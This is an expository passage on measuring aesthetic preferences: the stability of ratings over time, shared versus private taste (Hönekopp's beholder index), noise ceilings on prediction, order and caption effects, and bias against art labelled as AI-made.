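A longer gap gives people time to forget their answers, but it also gives their taste time to change. Höfel and Jacobsen (2003), in *Temporal stability and consistency of aesthetic judgments of beauty*, found signs of both problems when non-artists judged abstract graphic patterns. People answered consistently when a pattern was repeated within the task, and Höfel and Jacobsen concluded that they were not really judging it afresh. Over several months, stability fell markedly. (*Stability and Variability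 in Aesthetic Experience* (2017), a review from Jacobsen's department, gives the interval as several weeks.) Some of this fall would have occurred even if people's taste had not changed, because they could no longer copy their earlier answers.

The most detailed evidence on age comes from Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* They asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank eight pictures from least to most favourite in each of four sets: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later the participants ranked the pictures again, without having known beforehand that they would. The table gives the average number of places a picture moved between the two rankings.

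| Group | People | Average move, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| Students, 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| Adults, 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |
| Two random orders | – | 2.63 |

Rankings were more consistent than chance in every group, but even the students moved each picture by about one place. Stability was highest in early adulthood, contrary to the popular idea that tastes become more stable with age. However, the groups were small, and the elderly participants lived in Vienna while the rest were American. Four-year-olds may also have trouble ranking eight pictures, which would look the same in these figures as unstable taste.

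Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of 0.27 between the two sessions, and take it as evidence that preferences become less reliable within days. This is hard to reconcile with the average move across all groups of 1.44 places per picture, which would normally go with a rank correlation of 0.6 or 0.7. A typical person would get 0.27 only by leaving most of the pictures nearly in place and moving one or two from one end of the order to the other. The average moves are probably more trustworthy, because their chance level matches the theoretical value for eight items.

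Memory doesn't seem to explain much of the stability at two weeks. People who recognised more of the pictures ranked them somewhat more consistently, but recognition accounted for only 24% of the differences in consistency between people, and age affects both recognition and consistency. Pugach and colleagues also cite studies of people with Alzheimer's disease, who remember the pictures far worse than healthy people of the same age. Their preferences were about as stable as the healthy group's for most kinds of picture, though not for photographs of faces. If the patients can't recall their first order but still come close to reproducing it, something other than recall must produce the agreement.

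### Comparing retest figures

Pugach and colleagues cite a study by Johannes Hönekopp in which students' ratings of facial attractiveness had a retest reliability of 0.74 over one week. Kramer's participants had similar reliability within one sitting, 0.72 to 0.79, so a week's delay may lower reliability only slightly for faces. Nine adults who judged simple geometric shapes about five months apart had average correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. Deng (2022), in *The Idiosyncrasy of Preferences Across Domains*, had people rate faces, abstract art and money gambles twice in one session, and found the lowest reliability for the art.

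A retest correlation depends on how much the rater's preferences vary across the pictures as well as on the noise in her answers, so these results can't be ranked by noise alone. For example, a rater's single answers might have a noise standard deviation of 0.64, the uncorrected figure from the 75-picture experiment. If her latent preferences for a varied set have a standard deviation of 2, her two sets of ratings will correlate at about 0.91. If she rates eight landscapes that she likes almost equally, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the correlation drops to about 0.54, although her answers are no noisier. Similar preferences for the pictures may also explain some of the reshuffling in the two-week ranking study.

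A high retest correlation doesn't always mean that people rate each picture consistently. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) reports a retest correlation of 0.93, but this compares each person's average rating over all 24 pictures. It shows that people who gave higher ratings overall the first time tended to do so again. If Ruth had shuffled her ratings at random among the 24 pictures the second time, her average would have been identical. The study also gives a reason not to ask people how consistent they are instead of repeating the question. People could estimate the average of their ratings for a set of four pictures fairly well, but their estimates of the spread were almost unrelated to the actual spread. That spread was across different pictures, all of which they had rated. If Ruth has rated the harbour only once, she has even less basis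 for estimating how much her ratings of it would vary.

In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) showed 50 people thirty half-minute film clips of landscapes and dance twice, with a break of about 15 minutes in between. Half of the participants turned a dial throughout both viewings to show how much they were enjoying the clip. On average, a person's two traces for the same clip correlated at 0.65 for dance and 0.69 for landscapes, though slow-moving traces can correlate by accident. Everyone also gave each clip an overall rating, and the reliability of these ratings ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. These reliabilities are measured on a distance index, where 1 means identical ratings and −1 means the largest possible difference, so they are not directly comparable with the correlations. An index of 0.70 corresponds to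 a typical difference of about 15% of the length of the scale, or 0.9 of a point on a scale from 1 to 7, which is almost the same as the 0.91 that Pombo and colleagues found for photographs.

Clinicians often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce. Its basic form penalizes a 4 followed by a 5 as much as a 1 followed by a 5, so kappa can be low even for a rater who is never off by more than a point. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, people rated 3D models of children's faces after cleft lip surgery and rated them again two weeks later, and agreement between the two sessions was only slight to fair. The paper attributes this to the natural variability of aesthetic perception rather than a fault in the measurement, but a surgeon who relies on a single rating gets the same error in either case.

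### How many repeats to collect, and how far apart

A researcher who only wants to know how noisy the ratings are needs just two ratings per picture, provided that enough pictures are rated twice. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* illustrates what happens when too few pictures are repeated.

In that reanalysis of ratings by more than 1,500 twins, the researchers excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. In one part of the data, only 15 abstract images appeared twice. With 15 pairs, a person whose true retest correlation is 0.6 will fall below 0.5 about 30% of the time by chance. Such a rule also removes people who give steady ratings but like all the pictures about equally, and it makes the remaining sample look more reliable than the population.

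People differ in how consistently they rate, so one person's noise can't be used to estimate another's. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, participants rated 330 recordings in two sessions. The paper cites earlier work on pop singing in which only about half of the online participants reached a retest correlation of 0.5, and the study therefore calculated consistency separately for each rater.

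More repeats are worthwhile when the aim is an accurate rating of each picture. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The table applies this to ratings with a reliability of 0.74, as for the faces, and to less reliable ratings, at 0.50. The second column uses the corrected figure of 0.71 for the noise in one rating.

| Ratings averaged | Standard deviation of the random error | Reliability, starting from 0.74 | Reliability, starting from 0.50 |
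|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The second rating helps more than any later one. Two to four ratings are enough for most purposes, and the ten rounds that Mühlbauer and Rolke collected for their chairs are more than most studies need. Comparing items with similar ratings takes more than four. Suppose Ruth rates the harbour and the forest twice each on a slider, and they average 5.4 and 4.8. The random error in the gap between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is larger than the gap of 0.6. She would have to rate each picture about eleven times before a gap of that size was twice its standard deviation, so it would be less tedious to ask her to choose between the two.

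The gain from averaging depends on the errors in the answers being independent. If Ruth copies her first answer three times, the average of the four has the same error as the first. Her mood can have a similar effect. Suppose each rating has its own error with a variance of 0.5, and her mood adds an error with a variance of 0.2 that is the same for all her ratings on one day. The average of four ratings from one afternoon then has a variance of 0.2 + 0.5/4, or 0.325. With four ratings from separate days, it is 0.7/4, or 0.175. A researcher who asked four times in one afternoon wouldn't notice the problem, because her mood shifts all of Ruth's answers equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

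A gap of a week or two is a sensible default. It is long enough for moods to change and for people to forget most of their exact answers, and the results for faces suggest that taste changes little in that time. If both ratings must fit into one session, the researcher should put several dozen varied pictures between them, reshuffle the order, and use a slider without numbers. Checking that the average rating is the same in both rounds also helps, because repetition can change how much people like a picture.

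To find out whether taste lasts, a researcher needs a third round of ratings some months later. If Ruth's ratings correlate at 0.80 over a week but at 0.60 over six months, random error of the usual size can't explain the drop. Either her taste or the circumstances have changed, and the researcher can't tell which from the correlations alone.

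## Separating personal taste from shared taste and from noise

Suppose Ruth and Ines each rate the same sixty photographs, and their ratings correlate at 0.40. They may have different tastes, or they may have the same taste but rate too inconsistently for it to show clearly. To find out which, a researcher needs each woman to rate the photographs again, say a week later. If each woman's two sets of ratings also correlate at only 0.40, then Ines's ratings predict Ruth's as well as Ruth's own do, and nothing suggests a lasting difference between their tastes. If each woman's two sets correlate at 0.80, their tastes do differ.

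Random error weakens correlations, and statisticians undo the weakening with the correction for attenuation:

correlation between stable tastes = correlation between ratings / √(Ruth's reliability × Ines's reliability)

This gives 0.40/0.40 = 1 in the first case and 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 in the second. The correction estimates how similar two tastes are but doesn't recover either taste, and it is useless when people answer almost at random. If both reliabilities are 0.10, the correction turns an observed correlation of 0.08 into 0.8 and one of 0.12 into an impossible 1.2, although the difference between 0.08 and 0.12 could easily arise by chance.

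To separate shared taste, personal taste and noise, the researcher needs several people who each rate the same pictures at least twice. Repeated ratings from one person separate stable taste from noise, but they don't show how much of that taste other people share. With single ratings from many people, the researcher can estimate their shared taste but can't separate personal taste from noise.

### Variance components and the beholder index

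Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, used this design to measure how far people agree about attractive faces. The method splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + picture effect + judge effect + judge-by-picture interaction + error

Suppose a large group gives the harbour, the forest and the car park average ratings of 5, 4 and 3, and Ines's long-run answers are 5, 2 and 2. The group's overall mean is 4 and hers is 3, so her judge effect is −1. Someone with average taste who rates everything a point lower than the group would give 4, 3 and 2. Ines's answers differ from these by +1, −1 and 0. These differences are her interaction effects, which represent her private taste. Her 5 for the harbour equals the group's average, but because she rates a point lower overall, it means she likes that picture unusually well. If she gives it a 6 on one occasion, the point above her long-run answer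 is error.

A variance component is the variance of one of these parts. The picture component measures shared taste, and is large when people agree that some pictures are better than others. The interaction component measures private taste, and is large when individuals differ from the common view in the same way each time.

Researchers can estimate the components by analysis of variance, which gives a mean square (an average squared deviation) for each source of variation. In Hönekopp's first experiment, the mean square for error was 0.387, which estimates the error variance. The mean square for the interaction was 1.776, which estimates the error variance plus twice the interaction variance, because each judge rated each face twice. The interaction component is therefore (1.776 − 0.387)/2, or 0.694. Similar subtractions give 0.721 for faces and 0.267 for judges.

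Hönekopp's beholder index is the private share of all the stable variance. It has two versions:

b₁ = interaction / (interaction + faces)

b₂ = (interaction + judges) / (interaction + judges + faces)

The first version, b₁, treats differences between judges' averages as only differences in scale use, and the second, b₂, counts them as taste. For the first experiment, b₁ is 0.694/1.415, or 0.49, and b₂ is 0.961/1.682, or 0.57. Neither formula includes error, so an index of 0.49 means that private taste makes up 49% of the stable variance and a smaller share of the variance in the raw ratings.

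### Three experiments with faces

In each of Hönekopp's three experiments, people rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7 and rated them again a week later. The first used white faces and white judges. The second used a mixture of Asian, Black and white faces and judges, which Hönekopp expected to increase the role of private taste. The third had equal numbers of men and women in both the faces and the judges.

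| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 77 | 60 | 54 |
| Judges in the analysis | 30 | 31 | 100 |
| Correlation between two judges (first session) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Retest correlation | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance due to faces (shared taste) | 34.0% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Variance due to interaction (private taste) | 32.7% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Variance due to judges | 12.6% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
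| Error | 18.2% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| b₁ | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| b₂ | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Private taste counted about as much as shared taste in all three experiments. Hönekopp could not calculate confidence intervals for the index, so the differences between the experiments may be due to chance, but it is reassuring that the results were similar with such different faces and judges.

In the first experiment, private taste had a standard deviation of 0.83 points on the scale. Noise had a standard deviation of 0.62 points, close to the uncorrected 0.64 that Pombo and colleagues found for photographs. Judges disagreed widely even in small groups. In the second experiment, the face with the highest average was at least one judge's favourite, but another judge ranked it thirtieth out of sixty.

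In the third experiment, Hönekopp timed how long judges looked at the faces to find out which version of the index is more accurate. Judges looked longer at attractive faces than at unattractive ones. Those who gave higher ratings overall also looked longer overall, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, and Hönekopp concludes that some of the difference in judges' overall ratings reflects real differences in liking. That seems right, but the correlations are too weak to show how much, so the private share probably lies between b₁ and b₂.

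The choice of faces affects the index far more than the choice of version. Hönekopp reanalysed each experiment using only the middle half of the faces by average rating, and then only the top and bottom quarters. On average, b₁ was 0.84 for the middle faces and 0.35 for the extreme ones. The interaction component hardly changed (0.64 and 0.68), but the face component rose from 0.13 to 1.26. People disagreed about as much in both sets, but the extreme faces differed more in shared appeal. The claim that half of beauty is private therefore holds only for a set with a typical spread of attractiveness. A photographer choosing between ten good portraits of one sitter should expect the choice to depend mostly on private taste.

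### High reliability in a group average

Many psychologists had written that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Hönekopp traces the claim to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability for average ratings. If the judges' ratings are about equally spread out, alpha follows the formula for averaging repeated ratings, so it rises with both the number of judges and the average correlation between them. Eighty judges who correlate at only 0.10 have an alpha of (80 × 0.10)/(1 + 79 × 0.10), or 0.90. Their average ratings should therefore correlate at about 0.90 with those of another panel of the same size, which is useful to a researcher who needs stable averages. But the high alpha comes mostly from the number of judges, and shared taste accounts for only a tenth of the variance in a typical judge's ratings.

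For *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) collected beauty ratings of 900 photographs from 757 people, each of whom rated 225. When they split the raters into random halves, the two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at 0.40 on average. These results are compatible, because each half had about 95 raters per picture and the same formula gives 0.98 for 95 judges whose ratings correlate at 0.40. Brielmann and Pelli nevertheless write at one point that the consistency between groups indicates "broad agreement on what is considered beautiful", which is the inference Hönekopp warns against.

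They also had 59 people rate 45 of the pictures twice, and concluded that shared taste accounts for 19% of the variance in ratings, private taste for 58% and noise for 23%. These shares come from squared correlations, so they are not comparable with Hönekopp's. Two people's ratings vary together only through shared taste, so the unsquared correlation between them equals the shared fraction of the variance, ignoring differences in strictness. In Hönekopp's first experiment, 0.721/(0.721 + 0.694 + 0.387) is 0.40, the same as the observed correlation between judges. The squared correlation is lower because it measures how well one person's ratings predict another's, and the first person's ratings also contain private taste and noise.

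Without the squaring, shared taste accounts for about 40% of the variance in Brielmann and Pelli's data. Their average squared retest correlation was 0.77, so the average retest correlation was at most 0.88. That leaves up to 48% for private taste and at least 12% for noise. Private taste then makes up about 0.55 of the stable variance, instead of the 0.75 that their percentages imply. Its share therefore seems to be similar for everyday photographs and faces. The 0.55 may still be slightly high, because people gave both ratings in one sitting and the calculation counts any error they repeated from memory as private taste.

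A reliable average can also be far from most individual ratings. In their 2024 study, Pombo and colleagues found pictures with similar average beauty ratings but very different amounts of disagreement. On a seven-point scale, a photograph of tacos averaged 3.9 and one of a bookshop averaged 3.8. The bookshop's ratings clustered around the middle, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The tacos' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.1, with peaks at both the low and high ends. Each person in this part of the study rated a picture only once, so the spread includes noise. But noise with a variance of about 0.5, as in the 75-picture experiment, would be a small part of the tacos' variance of 4.4.

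### Faces, landscapes and art

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. Their 95 participants, all women, rated everything twice, a week apart. About half rated by their own taste, with these results:

| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to pictures (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
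| Variance due to interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Variance due to judges | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| b₁ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| b₂ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Noise explains little of the contrast between paintings and faces, since the retest correlations were 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. A narrower range of quality among the paintings can't explain all of it either. In Hönekopp's reanalysis, changing the range altered the shared component but not the private one. Here, the private component was twice as large for paintings as for faces (1.34 against 0.68). Alpha was high for both, at 0.92 for the paintings and above 0.98 for the faces, so reporting it alone would have hidden the difference.

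Leder and colleagues told the other participants to ignore their own taste and rate each item as people in general would. For faces, the average ratings under the two instructions correlated at 0.98, and b₁ fell to 0.27. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64. b₁ fell slightly, to 0.68, but the shared component did not grow, and error rose from 22.6% to 31.1% of the variance. The women apparently knew which faces other people find attractive but had little idea which abstract paintings other people like, as we would expect if people share little taste in abstract art.

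Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared more kinds of picture and found similar retest reliability for all of them, so differences in agreement reflect taste and not carelessness. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* uses their data to recalculate how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. An average over many people contains little except shared taste, so here it is right to square this correlation, which gives roughly the correlation between two individuals. The last column gives the agreement percentages that Chamberlain (2022), *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports for the same study.

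| Pictures | Correlation with everyone else's average | Squared | Agreement in Chamberlain's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 29% |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 | 0.16 | 12% (all architecture) |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 | 0.14 | |
| Art | 0.31 | 0.10 | 8% |

The order is probably more dependable than the numbers. The figure for faces is far above the 0.31 to 0.43 in Hönekopp's experiments, perhaps because the faces varied more in attractiveness. Chamberlain reports that an earlier study using pairwise choices also found more agreement about real-world scenes (46%) than about abstract images (20%), so the pattern doesn't depend on rating scales.

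Vessel and colleagues think that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, whereas art and buildings matter to different people in different ways. For example, people generally favour landscapes with open views and water (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018). The voice study tested whether this idea extends to sound, and its predictions failed. Lullabies, as the most universal kind of singing, should have produced the most agreement and opera the least, but listeners agreed about both to a similar degree, and less about pop. Preferences were highly individual for every style, even though a voice is as natural as a face.

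### How private tastes differ

Two people with different tastes may care about the same things to different degrees or want opposite things. Higashi (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The models place each item on a few dimensions, such as abstract to figurative, and give each person a weight on each one. In one model, people can differ only in how strongly they favour the end that the majority prefers. In a freer model, they can also favour the other end.

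For faces, the first model was generally enough. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and none had weights that ran against the majority's overall. For paintings, the freer model predicted better. Among 553 people, most preferred figurative art, but 28% fell on the opposite side of the main dimension of disagreement. They were the tail of a single-peaked distribution whose peak was close to neutral, not a separate group of abstract-art lovers. For these people the average rating is misleading, because it favours the pictures they like less.

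The 28% for paintings does not hold in every study. When 129 students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same works, hardly anyone's taste ran against the majority's. Higashi can't tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference, and formed the explanation for paintings after seeing the first results. The 0.74 that Leder and colleagues found may not hold elsewhere either, because it comes from young women in Vienna, mostly psychology undergraduates.

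In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people differ mainly in how close their taste is to the average, and that those with unusual taste in images tend to have unusual taste in sounds. Higashi's results partly agree. How closely people matched the majority in art was weakly related to how closely they matched it in fashion and landscapes, but a reversed preference in one area did not predict one in another. A careless rater's ratings also correlate poorly with the average, so a researcher should check retest reliability before concluding that someone's taste is unusual.

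### The noise ceiling on prediction

The square root of the reliability, which limits the validity of ratings, also limits how well anyone can predict them, even with complete knowledge of the person's taste. To derive the limit, let T be Ruth's stable rating of each picture and E the random error, so that her actual rating is T + E. A perfect predictor gives T every time. If E is unrelated to T, the covariance between T and T + E is just the variance of T, and so

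correlation = var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(T + E)) = SD(T) / SD(T + E) = √reliability

If ratings have a retest reliability of 0.74, as in Hönekopp's first experiment, a model's predictions can correlate with them at no more than √0.74, or about 0.86. A model with a correlation of 0.80 reaches 93% of that maximum.

A predictor that uses only the average taste has a lower ceiling. Its expected correlation with one person's ratings is at most the square root of the correlation between two people's ratings. The table compares the two ceilings. Its last two rows use correlations between people calculated from Leder and colleagues' variance components.

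| Ratings | Correlation between two people | Retest correlation | Ceiling, knowing only shared taste | Ceiling, knowing the person's own taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp, experiment 1) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Knowing the individual helps much more with paintings than with faces, as Higashi's predictions also show. For one set of faces, the average rating had a correlation of 0.590 with a new person's ratings, and adding 20 of her own ratings raised the correlation with her other ratings to 0.622. For paintings, adding 100 of her own ratings raised it from 0.432 to 0.575.

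These ceilings apply to single ratings by one person. Averaging two of Ruth's ratings would raise the ceiling from 0.86 to 0.92. The ceiling for the average of a large group is close to 1, so a model trained on average ratings can score very well and still predict individuals poorly.

The ceiling on a model's correlation with a person's responses is the square root of their reliability, not the reliability itself. In one of Higashi's datasets, people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. The model's predictions correlated at 0.338 with a person's later arrangements, which Higashi points out is higher than the reliability of the person's own arrangements, 0.309. But if the later arrangements were about as reliable, the ceiling was √0.309, or about 0.56, and the model was still well below it.

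Errors in the retest figure also carry over to the ceiling calculated from it. The ceiling will be too high if raters remember their first answers. A change of taste between sessions makes the ceiling too low for predictions made on the same day, so a good model may appear to beat it.

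## Testing whether wording, labels and neighbouring items move the rating

Suppose the harbour photograph that Ruth rated 5 had the caption "Fishing port, early evening". She might have given it a 4 if the caption had been about the collapse of the local fish stocks. To test whether captions have this effect, a researcher shows everyone the same photograph, randomly assigns each person one of the two captions, and compares the two groups' average ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste, strictness and everything else. Any difference between the average ratings is therefore a framing effect, apart from random error, which shrinks as the groups grow. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by wording, labels or presentation when the item judged stays the same.

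Comparing ratings of the same picture under two captions shows only the difference between the captions' effects. If ratings are half a point lower with the second caption, that caption may be making the picture look worse, or the first may be making it look better. Leaving the caption out doesn't give a rating free of context effects either, because people then guess what they are looking at.

Researchers can test wording in the same way, as long as both versions ask about the same thing. They could ask half the participants how beautiful a picture is and the other half how ugly it is, then reverse the second group's scores. (Developers can run the same check on their instructions to people who judge AI outputs.) Comparing "beautiful" with "likeable" wouldn't test framing, because the words refer to different latent preferences.

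When each person sees many pictures, half with one label and half with another, the researcher also has to swap the labels for half the participants. Otherwise the better pictures might happen to get the more flattering label. This swap, called counterbalancing, ensures that each picture appears equally often with each label. Randomisation balances differences only on average, but it includes those that nobody thought of.

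### The previous picture and the previous answer

A neighbouring picture can affect a rating in two opposite ways. In an assimilation effect, the rating moves towards the one the person has just given. In a contrast effect, it moves away from the appeal of the picture just before, as when a run of dull pictures made the harbour look better to Karl. Both can happen at once, and they partly cancel out because an appealing picture usually gets a high rating, which raises the next rating while the picture's appeal lowers it.

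To separate them, Pombo and colleagues needed a measure of the previous picture's appeal that was distinct from the answer the person had just given. In their third to sixth experiments, people rated 75 images, then rated them again in the same order and in a new order. For the new-order round, the model was

rating = constant + a · (first-round rating of this picture) + p · (rating just given to the previous picture) + s · (first-round rating of the previous picture)

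A positive p indicates assimilation and a negative s indicates contrast. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the change from a person's first-round ratings.

| Images | People | Previous answer (p) | Previous picture (s) | Change, same order | Change, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 50 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sunsets | 51 | 0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) | 1.31 | 1.31 |
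| One fashion model | 49 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Ellipses, rated for how squashed they looked | 35 | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

For the photographs of the model, a previous answer of 6 instead of 3 raises the next rating by 3 × 0.18, or 0.54 of a point. If the previous photograph's first-round rating was also three points higher, contrast reduces this increase by 0.09. The evidence for contrast in beauty ratings is weak, since the effect was barely significant for the model (p = 0.049) and not significant for sunsets.

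The result for varied photographs is slightly less clear than it looks, because the two ratings of the previous picture correlate at about 0.89. The model can therefore hardly separate p from s, but it can estimate their sum quite precisely. The sum is 0.04, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts it more than four standard errors above zero. Part of the sum could come from people who rate everything highly, since their previous answers are high too. An effect of 0.04 is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

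Pombo and colleagues think that people compare pictures when they are similar but not when they are varied. People may also rely on their last answer when they find a picture hard to rate. The weight on a picture's own first-round rating (a) fell from 0.86 for varied photographs to 0.59 for sunsets and 0.45 for the model. A slow drift in mood or strictness would also look like assimilation, because it raises or lowers neighbouring answers together.

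Earlier studies had found order effects in beauty ratings, but mostly with similar items such as faces. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019), each participant saw 40 paintings of scenery and still life, 20 times each in random order. They rated a painting higher after an attractive one and lower after an unattractive one. This surprised David Alais, one of the researchers, who says in Neuroscience News' *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* that many people expect the opposite. *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories* (2024) reports the same kind of effect in more than 300 people who rated food images.

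Assimilation seems to come largely from the act of answering. Pegors and colleagues (2015) found it in ratings of a face's attractiveness even when the previous question was about how dark another face's hair was. But Tousignant and Bodner, whom Pombo and colleagues cite, found contrast in beauty ratings of photographs, even when they warned participants about it. A study that measures only the net effect of the previous picture could find either assimilation or contrast, depending on which was stronger.

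### Random order in group averages and individual ratings

The last two columns of the table also show how much the order changes a single rating. When the order stays the same, the previous picture shifts the rating equally in both rounds, so the shift cancels out of the change between rounds. With a new order, the two rounds have different shifts, and their variances add. For the model, the variance of the change rose from 1.28 to 1.44. Half of that increase is the variance of the shift in one rating, about 0.08, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29.

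Suppose 50 people, including Ruth and Tom, rate these photographs, each in a different random order. Ruth sees one photograph after a poor shot, which lowers her rating of it by 0.29. Tom sees the same photograph after a good shot, which raises his rating by 0.29. Across all 50 people these shifts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.29/√50, or 0.04, in the average rating. But Ruth's rating is still 0.29 too low, however many people take part.

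Ruth has to rate the photographs again in new orders to reduce the error in her results. Repeating the same order would leave the error in place and make her look more consistent than she is, as the smaller changes in the same-order column show.

Shuffling doesn't remove the influence of the set as a whole. If the other 74 pictures are all spectacular sunsets, the harbour will always follow one unless it is shown first. To measure this influence, a researcher has to show the harbour in different sets to different people.

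### Captions and mood

In *Bad Beauty* (Duer, Weiler and Jacobsen, 2026), 501 German speakers saw 25 photographs of sources of pollution, some of them attractive pictures, and answered "Is this a beautiful picture?" on a seven-point scale. Each photograph came with a short text. One randomly assigned group read general information about the place, and the other read about the damage to the environment. The average rating was 3.73 with the neutral texts and 3.21 with the negative ones, a difference of half the standard deviation between people (d = 0.50). The team's first *Bad beauty* study (2024) also found lower ratings with negative texts, among 460 people.

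Duer and colleagues also tried to change people's mood. Before seeing the photographs, participants spent at least three minutes on funny passages from children's essays, a neutral extract about changing ideas of the universe, or a description of two executions by electric chair. Ratings averaged 3.59 after the funny passages, 3.49 after the neutral extract and 3.33 after the executions. The difference between good and bad mood was significant (d = 0.25), but the overall comparison of the three groups was not (p = 0.081).

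A separate test on 72 people had shown that the texts changed mood. In the main study, the researchers asked about mood only at the end, because asking beforehand can remove mood's effect on later judgements. By then the photographs and captions had also influenced mood, so nobody knows how much of the original mood lasted through the ratings.

The effect of the captions depended on how concerned people were about nature. Among those who read the negative captions, people who scored 50 points higher on a 100-point measure of concern for nature gave ratings about 0.6 of a point lower. Among those who read the neutral captions, concern for nature made almost no difference, although the photographs showed the same polluted places.

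### Labelling a picture as made by AI

Many recent experiments use the same design to test whether people value a picture less when they believe AI made it. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled their results and found that the label had a small negative effect on feelings and valuations, including beauty and liking, and a moderate one on judgements of meaning. The results varied a lot between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger in online experiments and among older people. In the same article, de Rooij cautions that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, which may provoke a stronger reaction than the way artists really use it.

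Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, randomly labelled 30 AI-made paintings "human-created" or "AI-created", separately for each person. In their second study, which analysed ratings from 148 people, the human label raised beauty ratings by 0.23 of a point on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.15 to 0.31), ratings of profundity by 0.37 and ratings of monetary worth by 0.52. The label therefore seems to affect how beautiful people find a painting less than how profound or valuable they think it is.

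The effect of a label also depends on how people view the paintings. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, used AI-made paintings that people in a pretest couldn't reliably tell from human work. In their first study, 65 people saw the paintings in pairs, one labelled as AI-made and the other as human-made. They liked a painting 0.42 of a point less on a seven-point scale when it had the AI label (standard error 0.04). Showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged the effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

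In the second study, one group saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and the AI label lowered their liking by 0.11. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about the painting's meaning, and the label lowered their liking by 0.45. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. However, the groups differed in viewing time, mental load and instructions. The researchers told the second group to consider the intended creative meaning, which encourages people to take the creator into account.

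Labels need to be assigned at random because liking a picture may affect who people think made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made. People who judged their own favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to call it human-made than other pictures, after allowing for differences between people and pictures. They may have liked it more because they thought a person made it, or thought a person made it because they liked it. Assigning labels at random rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't show what people believe when they see no label.

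### Titles, background information and prices

Information about an artwork can also raise its ratings. Casteau and Smith (2024), in *How does contextual information affect aesthetic appreciation and gaze behavior*, gave people either a title alone or a title with information about the work's design or meaning. The added information increased appreciation of abstract works and had less effect on figurative ones. But *The impact of contextual information on aesthetic engagement of artworks* reports smaller effects for Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings than for the other works it tested, so abstract art may not always benefit more.

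That study also illustrates why order matters. In the first experiment, everyone saw the paintings without information, then with one kind, then with two, so any rise in the ratings could have come from seeing the paintings repeatedly. The second experiment randomised the order of the information and still found an effect.

People may rate a painting higher when it comes with an explanation without getting more pleasure from it. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* finds that information increases non-experts' understanding and interest more than it increases how pleasant they find the work.

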